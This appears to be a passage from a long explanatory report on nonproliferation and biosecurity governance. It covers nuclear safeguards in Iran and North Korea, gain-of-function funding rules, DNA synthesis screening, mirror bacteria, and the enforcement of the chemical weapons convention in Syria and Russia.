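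**A. Q. Khan**, a Pakistani metallurgist, got around the exporters' controls. He worked for a Dutch engineering firm in the 1970s and took home designs for enrichment equipment and the names of suppliers. After helping Pakistan to build its bomb, he and his partners sold equipment and designs to Iran, Libya and North Korea. They ordered parts from firms in several countries, including a workshop in Malaysia, and shipped goods through Dubai. The trade had moved to places where controls were weaker. In 2003 American and European authorities stopped a ship carrying parts to Libya, and the network collapsed soon afterwards, after well over a decade in business. In 2004 the UN Security Council ordered every state, including those outside the suppliers' groups, to adopt export controls on such goods.

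North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. They soon found that their samples didn't match what the government had declared about its plutonium. The audit worked, but nobody could make North Korea comply. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994 until 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003, tested its first bomb in 2006 and had carried out six tests by 2017.

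**Iran** was one of the treaty's first members. In 2025 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run an undeclared, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s and had used some undeclared nuclear material in it. Iran denies ever having sought a bomb. It applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from 2003 to 2006. It did so again from January 2016, under a deal in which the major powers lifted sanctions in exchange for limits on its nuclear work. The United States pulled out of the deal in 2018. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, according to the IAEA (2025).

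The deal had limited enrichment to 3.67%. Iran later enriched uranium to 60%, close to the roughly 90% that weapons require, and is the only state without nuclear weapons to have done so. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to that level. By the IAEA's measure, that would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

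### After the strikes on Iran

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States hit three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran's parliament then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

Before the attacks, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost every day. By November 2026 they still couldn't account for the 440.9 kg or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency hadn't had a full picture for about 17 months, though it aims to detect a loss within a month. The strikes badly damaged or destroyed the three enrichment plants, and Grossi thought they had considerably delayed any Iranian bomb, but they also ended the inspections that had established how much material Iran had.

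Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites again came under attack, as Arab News reports in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The heaviest fighting wound down in April. In June the United States and Iran signed an interim accord that provided for 60 days of talks. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reported that Grossi believed the accord required inspections, while Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to allow any. Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power station in September, but none of the other facilities.

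On 9 September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against and can veto any action by the Council, so the referral will probably change little. An Iranian spokesman argued that the supposed breach resulted from the American and Israeli attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks may explain why Iran has closed the bombed sites, but not the original finding of uranium traces at undeclared places, which came before them.

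Iran also complains that military action has twice followed IAEA findings. Other governments may notice this too, and a state has less reason to let inspectors in if it expects their reports to help its enemies justify or plan an attack.

### The 2026 review conference

Members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The 2026 meeting ended in New York on 22 May without an agreed document, as did the 2015 and 2022 meetings. Members last agreed on one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

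Iran was a major obstacle to agreement at the 2026 NPT Review Conference. The final draft included a sentence saying Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on keeping it, while Iran rejected it and objected that negotiators had dropped an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. This account comes from Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), which cites anonymous diplomats. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, treats the dispute over Iran as the sole cause of the deadlock. But the conference president, Do Hung Viet, said more than one section had caused difficulties, and he never put the draft to a decision.

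By then, negotiators had weakened even the draft, removing expressions of concern about North Korea's nuclear programme and a call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a replacement for New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals, which had expired in February. Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". But the NPT doesn't depend on these documents and remains in force.

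### Why so few states built the bomb

Supporters of the treaty can point out that nuclear weapons have spread more slowly since the middle of 1968. Between 1945 and then, six states acquired them, if Israel is counted, or about one every four years. In the 58 years since, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have acquired them, or about one state every 14 years. The first three were outside the treaty when they built their first weapons, and North Korea left before its first test.

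But states choose whether to join the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out because they wanted to keep the option of a bomb, while many members never wanted one. The states most determined to have nuclear weapons may also have built them first, in which case the spread of these weapons would have slowed even without the treaty. One of the works that Hatz reviews argues that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons. On that view, the treaty succeeded partly because of great-power interests that already existed.

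Security guarantees explain some of the most important cases. West Germany, Japan and South Korea all had the industry to build a bomb, and all relied on American protection. Trager thinks such guarantees have eased the fears of states that would otherwise be at a disadvantage under the treaty. But they have not always been enough. Britain and France built bombs even though they were American allies, and South Korea started its secret programme when it doubted that American troops would stay. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for written assurances, which were weaker than a promise to defend it. Russia, one of the states that gave those assurances, invaded in 2014 and again in 2022.

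Cost is a weaker barrier to building nuclear weapons than it might seem. Pakistan and North Korea built them despite being poor, while much richer countries did not. But the expense gives other countries time to respond. A programme that needs large plants and years of work gives inspectors and intelligence services a chance to find it, and other governments a chance to threaten or bargain.

Coercion has worked better on allies than on enemies. The United States could stop South Korea and Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons because both depended on it for their defence. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq responded by putting far more effort into a secret enrichment programme. That programme ended only after Iraq lost a war and underwent years of inspections. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his programme peacefully, but eight years later rebels backed by NATO air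 strikes overthrew and killed him. North Korean officials have since cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons.

None of these explanations covers every case, and several often applied at once. South Korea, for example, ratified the treaty in 1975 under American pressure while it still had American protection. The treaty gave inspectors a right to look for secret work and gave governments a common rule to enforce. It was least effective when no powerful state had both the leverage and the will to act on what inspectors found.

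Trager mentions critics who say the bargain did harm because sharing civilian nuclear technology led some states to build weapons they would not otherwise have built. India's Canadian reactor fits that argument. But without the offer of technology, the treaty might have attracted fewer members, and there would then have been fewer inspections of nuclear plants. Nobody can say with much confidence which effect is larger.

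### Replacing highly enriched uranium

Scientists use research reactors to study materials and to make radioactive substances for medicine. From the 1950s onwards, the United States and the Soviet Union supplied highly enriched uranium to many of these reactors, some of which were at universities with little security. Anyone who stole enough of it would have avoided the hardest step in making a bomb, which is producing the enriched uranium.

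In 1978 the United States began a programme to convert such reactors to low-enriched uranium, which contains less than 20% uranium-235 and is not practical for a weapon. Converting a reactor without losing much performance usually required a denser fuel, which engineers had to develop and test first. More than 100 research reactors and isotope plants have since converted or shut down. That total includes both converted facilities, which still do their work, and closed ones, many of which were old.

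Some of the most powerful research reactors in the United States and Europe were still using highly enriched uranium in the early 2020s, decades after the programme began, because no suitable replacement fuel was ready. Regulators let them continue in the meantime, which allowed scientists to keep working but left a risk in place.

Medicine was a harder problem, because hospitals use the radioactive substance technetium-99m in tens of millions of scans a year. Producers make most of it by irradiating uranium in reactors, and for decades they used highly enriched uranium. Technetium-99m decays within days, so nobody can stockpile it, and a badly timed ban on highly enriched uranium would have left patients without scans.

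In 2012, the US Congress passed a law to end exports of highly enriched uranium for this purpose after seven years. The law allowed the government to delay the cut-off if supplies of the medical material looked too small, and it funded work on alternatives. The export ban took effect in January 2022, after officials certified that there was enough of the material from other sources. By 2023, the large producers in Australia, South Africa, the Netherlands and Belgium were all using low-enriched uranium.

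A committee of the US National Academies estimated in 2009 that the switch would raise costs by less than 10% for most large producers. Repairs to old reactors in Canada and the Netherlands, not the switch, caused the serious shortages that hospitals suffered in 2009 and 2010.

The United States had leverage as the main supplier of highly enriched uranium to Western isotope producers, and it paid for much of the research into replacements. Afghan farmers got no such help when they lost their fertiliser. The isotope producers also had years of warning and a working substitute before the old material was cut off. South Africa's research reactor, which had made medical isotopes with highly enriched uranium from the country's old weapons programme, switched to low-enriched fuel in 2009.

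## Gain-of-function research and its equipment

Inspectors can measure how much uranium a plant holds, but measuring stocks of viruses and bacteria is little help because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a sample too small to see. Governments have instead restricted who may work with dangerous pathogens, which experiments receive public money and, more recently, who may buy the equipment and DNA.

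The most disputed restrictions concern gain-of-function research. In its widest sense, the term covers any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger property, including harmless work such as engineering bacteria to make insulin. In the political debate, it means experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease, or resist vaccines or drugs.

Even with that narrower meaning, it isn't always clear which experiments count, partly because researchers often can't tell beforehand what an experiment will produce. The research can also overlap with drug development. A team developing an antibiotic needs to know how bacteria might become resistant to it, and finding out may involve working with resistant bacteria.

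A dispute over research in Wuhan shows that the wording of a rule can determine which experiments it covers. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) helped pay for experiments there in which mice infected with altered bat coronaviruses became sicker than mice infected with the original virus. Critics called this gain-of-function research. NIH replied that its rules did not apply, because nobody had shown that these bat viruses could infect people.

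US officials have drawn the line in four different places since 2014:

| US rule | What it covers | What happens to covered work |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 funding pause | Making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals or more contagious among them | No new federal money |
| 2017 framework | Enhancing any pathogen that could cause a human pandemic | Extra review before funding |
| 2024 policy | The same, plus risky work on a long list of agents and toxins | Extra review by the institution and the funder |
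| 2026 policy | Making any agent that harms people, animals or plants more dangerous, if the consequences for society could be serious | No federal money |

### Asilomar

The first halt came in July 1974, when eleven leading American researchers, headed by Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms). They feared that common gut bacteria might acquire genes from cancer viruses or new resistance to antibiotics, and then escape the lab.

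Researchers generally complied, and the pause was short. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. They advised against a few experiments. NIH turned these principles into guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them in 1979, as evidence grew that the early fears had been exaggerated. By the early 1980s most recombinant DNA work needed no special approval.

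The rules hindered some research while they lasted. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to get bacteria to make human insulin had to work in a high-containment laboratory in England, because the guidelines required the strictest precautions for human genes. A rival team working with the company Genentech succeeded first, using a gene that chemists had built from scratch, which the guidelines did not cover. Since the medicine was still developed, the rules mostly hurt the Harvard team.

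James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter. In hindsight, the pause probably prevented little or no harm. But the scientists did not know that in 1974, and they paused certain experiments for only a few months while they worked out how to do them safely.

The guidelines still apply, though only to institutions with NIH support. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a replacement that would extend the rules to all biohazards and cut paperwork for low-risk work. The new rules would cover natural disease-causing agents as well as modified ones, according to NIH's comparison of the old and new rules (2026). The proposal was still a draft in mid-November.

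### Bird flu and the voluntary pause

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely passed between people. The teams wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread between mammals, and which genetic changes health officials should watch for.

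A US advisory board first recommended that journals leave out the details, then supported publication after reviewing revised papers. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his paper to an American journal. Both papers appeared in 2012.

Meanwhile, in January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to this kind of work. The field was small, and its leading members had signed. The halt lasted about a year. The researchers themselves ended it in January 2013, saying that governments had had time to review their policies, although American-funded researchers still had to wait for new US rules.

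### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

The next pause came from the government, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories in the summer of 2014. Dozens of workers may have been exposed to live anthrax, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. In October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked researchers to pause existing projects voluntarily.

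NIH found that the pause covered 21 projects and later exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS. Some MERS researchers had complained that the pause held up work on animal models for testing treatments while the disease was killing people in the Middle East. The other eleven projects stayed on hold until the pause ended in December 2017.

Under the framework that replaced it, a panel at the health department reviewed proposals to enhance potential pandemic pathogens before NIH could fund them. The framework exempted surveillance and vaccine development. By 2021 the panel had reviewed only three projects. Critics thought NIH was sending the panel too few and objected that it deliberated in secret. The public learned from a news report in 2019 that the government had approved new work by Kawaoka and Fouchier.

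The Biden administration published a broader policy in May 2024, which gave universities more responsibility for identifying risky projects. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that suspended federally funded work that might be "dangerous gain-of-function" research and required a new policy within 120 days.

### What is in force now

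The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July, more than ten months late. It replaced the 2024 policy and three older ones. It bars federal funding for work that is likely enough to produce any of seven outcomes and whose results could seriously harm society. The outcomes include more harmful or more contagious pathogens, pathogens that infect new hosts, resistance to vaccines or treatments, and the re-creation of extinct pathogens such as the 1918 flu virus.

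If a project only might lead to one of these outcomes, a new independent board must review it to make sure that it will not. Scientists who find that their research may have led to one must stop at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose its federal grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. The policy exempts research done purely on computers unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on the government's list of concerns.

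Parts of this system were still missing in mid-November 2026. The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the board and 120 days (180 in another passage) to issue guidance. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, listed no guidance from NIH. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects flagged in 2025 will stay paused until NIH sets its own requirements.

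About half of the 40 halted projects concern tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news report in the journal Science. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it with antibiotics, so experts don't normally regard it as a likely source of a sudden pandemic. Some of the other projects study antibodies and do not use pathogens directly. NIH has since paused at least a few more projects.

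Privately funded research is mostly outside the ban. A university or company that takes federal money for life sciences must check all its research, including privately funded work, and report anything dangerous once a year. The government "strongly" encourages these institutions to stop the dangerous work but bars only the use of federal money for it. Institutions without federal funding need not report anything, though ignoring the policy may count against them if they later apply for federal money. The government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would take a new law.

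One older US law does cover private laboratories. Since the early 2000s, anyone who holds certain especially dangerous pathogens and toxins has had to register with the government and pass a security check. Some experiments with them also need official approval. But the law relies on a list, so it can miss a new pathogen. European Union law is broader in that every laboratory, however it is funded, must notify the authorities of work with genetically modified microorganisms above the lowest risk class, and must get consent for the riskiest kinds.

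The American approach has more reach than its limits suggest, because many laboratories depend on money from NIH, the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. But a rich company or a foreign government can do the research without NIH money.

### The case for the research

Virologists who defend the experiments say that viruses already undergo the same kinds of changes in nature. H5N1 has spread among wild birds and mammals and has infected American dairy cattle since 2024. If scientists know which changes make a virus more dangerous, they can look for those changes in samples from farms and hospitals, and officials can prepare vaccines sooner. US health officials consider such markers when they rank flu strains by pandemic risk.

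They also worry about work that nobody meant to stop. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the 2026 policy will frighten scientists away from infectious disease research in general, 虎嗅网 reports. Researchers run experiments because they don't know the results, she points out, so they can hardly promise them in advance. Other specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) fear that the country will be less ready for the next outbreak.

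The government disputes this. ASPR's official summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, presents the policy as a single clear standard that will not interfere with basic research or medical countermeasures. That is hard to reconcile with the halted antibody projects. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long called for tighter controls, thinks the wording is so vague that officials could apply it either too loosely or too strictly.

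### The case against it

Critics point out that laboratories leak. After the SARS outbreak of 2003 ended, researchers caught the virus in laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. The Beijing infections spread outside the laboratory and killed a researcher's mother. The flu strain that spread worldwide in 1977 was almost identical to one from the 1950s, and many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. These were natural viruses, so the cases show that pathogens get out, but not how an enhanced one would behave. Whether Covid-19 began with a laboratory accident is still disputed.

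Critics also think the benefits are small. A change that makes one strain more contagious may do nothing in another, and surveillance in many countries is too patchy to spot such a change in time. Vaccine makers can work from the strains that are spreading. The French virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the ban and says it covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

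Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the danger in 2014. American high-containment laboratories had reported four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or a 0.2% chance per laboratory per year. They put the chance that one infection with a contagious new flu would start a pandemic at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year. Because a pandemic could kill many millions, they estimated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory did such work.

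Fouchier replied that average infection rates were a poor guide to the risk in his own laboratory, where vaccinated staff worked with extra layers of protection. He calculated that an accident there would lead to onward spread less than once in 33 billion years, a risk more than three million times smaller than the lower of the estimates he was disputing. His calculation assumes that the safeguards work as designed and fail independently, which is optimistic given what happened in federal laboratories in 2014. The estimates he disputed are based on only four infections, none with an enhanced flu virus.

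### What the pauses achieved

If each of the eleven projects halted from 2014 to 2017 counts as one laboratory of the kind Lipsitch and Inglesby had in mind, the pause removed about 35 laboratory-years of risk. On their figures, it had about a 0.35% to 3.5% chance of preventing a pandemic. With odds that low, the absence of a laboratory pandemic in those years is no evidence that the pause worked. Yet the same figures imply that it saved between 70,000 and 49 million lives on average, while Fouchier's figure implies that it saved practically none.

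During the pause, the government paid the consultancy Gryphon Scientific for a proper risk assessment. The report, more than 1,000 pages long, compared the risks of different experiments but did not estimate how often accidents would happen, because too little was known about human error in laboratories. Better accident records would help with such estimates, and NIH's draft biosafety policy would require institutions to report every incident in their high-containment laboratories, including possible exposures.

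The evidence on lost knowledge is no better. NIH responded to the MERS researchers' specific complaint by granting exemptions. Scientists can list projects that stopped, but nobody has shown that a vaccine or treatment arrived late because of the 2012 or 2014 pause. Researchers could learn more from the current halt, because it covers more projects, many with ordinary medical aims.

### Laboratory equipment

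Making a dangerous pathogen takes equipment as well as knowledge, and the main restrictions on that equipment are export controls. The Australia Group is an informal association of more than 40 governments that tries to keep its members' exports out of biological and chemical weapons programmes. Its common list of controlled goods includes high-containment laboratory equipment, larger fermenters (tanks for growing microbes), certain freeze-dryers and some machines that make DNA.

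The list is not legally binding, but members put it into their own laws, so an exporter in the United States or the European Union needs a licence to ship listed goods to many destinations. In January 2025 the United States added export controls on some advanced machines for analysing cells and proteins.

These controls generally don't restrict domestic buyers, because the same equipment is used to make vaccines, enzymes and beer. Many countries now manufacture fermenters, including some outside the group, so the controls limit supply much less than they do for uranium enrichment equipment. They can still delay a government trying to equip a weapons programme discreetly. They are less useful against a small group, which needs less equipment and can buy it locally or second-hand.

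### Screening orders for DNA

Synthetic DNA is a more promising chokepoint. Scientists order custom sequences from companies that print the DNA and send it by post. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with databases of pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it asks who the customer is and what the DNA is for before deciding whether to fill the order.

Concern about synthetic DNA began in 2002, when researchers used it to make poliovirus. Private groups took the first steps toward screening, and by the mid-2000s companies could voluntarily use screening software (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). Voluntary federal guidance followed in 2010 (AEI, *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*). ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* introduced the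 first requirement, that scientists with federal life sciences grants buy from suppliers that screened.

The executive order of May 2025 told officials to revise or replace this framework within 90 days. They took 18 months. The policy that emerged on 5 November 2026 is much stricter, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Certified suppliers must:

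- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) with software that a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has verified;
- check who their customers are;
- report flagged orders to the authorities;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The agency will also test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. The old system let companies vouch for themselves. NIH grantees must start buying all their synthetic DNA from certified suppliers by 13 July 2027. Until then, the older NIH requirements remain in effect, according to Harvard Medical School.

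The policy still applies only to recipients of federal life-science funding. Private companies and individuals without that funding may buy from anyone, and a supplier that serves only them has no duty to screen. Large suppliers will probably screen everyone, because running two systems is awkward and they want federally funded customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks the same incentive could spread screening abroad without a treaty, since foreign suppliers also want to sell to American laboratories.

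Unusually, much of the synthetic DNA industry wants to be regulated. In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who runs a company that sells synthetic DNA, calls present screening "largely an honor system". Screening costs money and delays some orders, and a company that turns a customer away may lose the sale to one that doesn't screen. A law requiring every company to screen would remove that advantage. In June 2026, scientists, technologists and former White House officials used GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) to ask for mandatory screening.

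Two screening bills in the US Congress, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, had not passed by mid-November 2026. NTI wants Congress to combine them into a law covering every supplier. A California bill would create similar duties within that state. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal duty across the European Union if the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. Britain's 2024 screening guidance is voluntary.

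A national law would still not cover foreign suppliers, and a determined buyer might need only one careless supplier in any country. About 34% of the world's DNA synthesis companies are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which recommends that the United States and China discuss screening in their talks on AI.

For that reason Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), who work for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, set two linked goals for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and they want to keep buyers from finding out which ones don't. A buyer who has to pick a supplier at random would then have at least a four in five chance of facing a check, but the 80% matters much less if buyers can find out which suppliers don't screen. The three also warn that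 advances in biology and AI are making existing screening less reliable, and that they may one day have to give it a lower priority.

### DNA printers in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so there is no order for an outside company to inspect. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* warned that national and international rules did not adequately address the risk.

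The 2024 framework applied to the sale of these machines, and the November 2026 policy also applies to their use. A certified machine must refuse any job that a verified screening program has not authorised, with narrow exceptions for working offline. Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy only certified machines from 11 October 2027. As with DNA orders, private buyers are exempt. Export rules cover some of the machines but do not apply to domestic sales.

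Building the check into benchtop synthesisers makes sense while there are few manufacturers and the machines are still limited. It will be harder once laboratories own thousands of older machines without the check. As far as Monrad and colleagues can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines.

### Mirror bacteria

All known life builds its proteins and DNA from molecules of the same handedness. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the mirror images of those molecules. Nobody has made one. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror life themselves, published an article in Science asking that nobody create one.

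They reasoned that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. Many of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would have the same trouble. If a mirror bacterium could find enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The group thought such an organism was at least ten years away. They wanted funders to refuse to support its creation but keep supporting work on individual mirror molecules, some of which may be useful as long-lasting drugs.

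The American policy of July 2026 adopts part of this by counting the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which federal money may not fund. According to 虎嗅网, no government had outlawed making them by September 2026. Some scientists consider a ban premature. They can point to Asilomar, where experts overestimated the danger of organisms they had not yet studied. A mirror bacterium might starve outside the laboratory, and a badly worded ban could hinder the work on drugs.

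Still, waiting for more evidence has a drawback, because testing how a whole mirror bacterium behaves would require somebody to make one. Studying mirror molecules can answer some questions about immunity, but researchers can't begin with a weakened version and relax the rules as they learn, as they did with bacteria in the 1970s. Stopping now would also disrupt little, because no company sells a product that depends on mirror bacteria and few scientists have built careers on them. Bird flu researchers had laboratories, staff and grants to lose when they paused in 2012.

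## Chemical and biological weapons

Governments allow research on dangerous pathogens because much of it is useful, but almost all of them have banned weapons made from germs or poisons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only the use of such weapons in war, so states went on making and storing them. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also prohibit making and keeping them. More than 185 countries belong to each.

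The prohibitions are nearly the same, but negotiators gave only the chemical treaty a staff of inspectors.

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Members' reports on their own activities | Compulsory | Expected, but many members send none |
| Routine inspections | About 240 a year at full strength | None |
| What a member can do if it suspects another | Demand an inspection at short notice | Complain to the UN Security Council |
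| Weapons destroyed under the treaty's inspectors | About 72,300 tonnes | None |
| Largest known violation | Syria's hidden weapons and repeated attacks | The Soviet Union's secret programme |

### How the chemical industry kept working

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts unless somebody holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, in a type and amount that fit that purpose. A waterworks can therefore buy chlorine, but an air force that drops it on a town is using a chemical weapon. The definition also covers toxic chemicals that nobody has invented yet.

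Inspectors could never monitor every toxic chemical on the market, so the convention sorts the most worrying ones into three lists, called schedules.

| Schedule | Civilian use | Example | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none | Sarin | At most one tonne per country, for research, medicine or protection |
| 2 | Moderate | Thiodiglycol, used in inks | Plants declare their output above 1 kg to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical |
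| 3 | Large | Phosgene, used in plastics | Plants declare their output above 30 tonnes a year |

Companies report to their own government, which sends a declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Many plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals must report too. The OPCW picks plants to visit, giving 48 hours' notice for Schedule 2 and five days for Schedule 3. Its inspectors check that the plant matches its declaration and isn't making anything on Schedule 1. Managers may cover equipment or withhold papers to protect trade secrets, as long as they can satisfy the inspectors some other way.

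An ordinary plant can go many years without one of these visits. Several thousand plants are eligible, and in November 2026 Britain welcomed a budget that would bring industry inspections back up to 241 a year (*Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, British Department for Energy Security & Net Zero).

Complying with the Chemical Weapons Convention means some paperwork and an occasional interruption for most firms. American chemical manufacturers helped to work out the inspection rules and lobbied the US Senate to approve the treaty in 1997. They also could have lost exports if the United States stayed out, because the convention restricts trade in listed chemicals with non-members. The industry estimated that about $600 million of yearly exports would be at risk.

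Routine inspections cover only declared plants. To check anywhere else, a member of the convention can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, with as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. The accused government cannot refuse, and the OPCW's 41-member council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. Yet by 2025 no state had requested one. A government that accuses another and finds nothing will be embarrassed, may reveal what its spies know, and can expect a demand to inspect its own sites in return.

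### Destroying the stockpiles

Eight countries declared a total of about 72,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. Russia had the most, around 40,000 tonnes, and finished destroying them in 2017. The United States destroyed its last munition in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, and OPCW (2023) confirmed that all declared stockpiles had been destroyed.

The original deadline was 2007, with extensions possible to 2012, so the United States was more than ten years late. The whole American effort took over 30 years, according to an editorial from VOA, the US government's broadcaster. Much of the delay occurred because people living near the depots objected to incinerators, and Congress paid for other methods at two sites. Inspectors could see the remaining weapons throughout, so other countries had little reason to suspect that the United States was keeping them on purpose.

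Inspectors can confirm the destruction only of what a government admits to having, however, and Syria did not admit to everything.

### Syria

In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, and killed more than 1,000 people by the American count. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks, under American and Russian pressure and to avoid air strikes, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals at 26 locations. Foreign ships took the chemicals away in 2014, and other countries destroyed them.

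Even so, attacks continued. Syrian helicopters dropped chlorine on rebel towns from 2014, and in April 2017 a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Industry inspections played no part in detecting these attacks. Investigators interviewed survivors and doctors, tested samples from victims and bomb craters, and examined the remains of munitions. They also compared the Khan Shaykhun sarin with the ingredients Syria had surrendered in 2014, and the chemical traces matched.

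Other governments disagreed about how to respond. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017 and struck again with Britain and France in 2018. Russia, Syria's ally, used its Security Council veto in 2017 to end the joint UN–OPCW team that had been identifying those responsible for the attacks. The OPCW's members then voted to let the organisation do this itself, and in 2021 they took away Syria's voting rights. By January 2026, OPCW investigators had attributed seven attacks, according to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy*. Government forces had carried out most of them, though Islamic State had used sulphur mustard. Confirmed attacks became rare after 2018, but by then the government had recaptured most of the towns it had been attacking.

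Inspectors had doubted Syria's declaration for years. They had found gaps and inconsistencies in it, and in 2023 the OPCW repeated that it could not consider the declaration accurate and complete, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Inspectors could not prove what was missing until rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government let them in.

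Associated Press (2026) reported that dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets were found in May 2026. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to a United Nations summary of a Security Council meeting. In *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, Fadel Abdulghany calls Syria's 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud.

Syria corrected its declaration in June and got its voting rights back in July. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, all unfilled. Inspectors have raised 26 questions about the declaration since 2014, and 19 are still open. In *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Arms Control Today that he doubts a completely accurate declaration is possible.

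Libya did much the same. Muammar Gaddafi declared a chemical weapons stockpile in 2004 but left out some shells, which the government that replaced him in 2011 reported.

Russia is a harder case for the convention because other countries cannot threaten it as they threatened Syria. In 2018, months after inspectors certified that Russia's declared stockpile had been destroyed, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy in England. A woman later died after coming across the poison. Britain blames Russian military intelligence, but Russia denies involvement. The convention's members responded in 2019 by adding Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the first change to its lists of chemicals.

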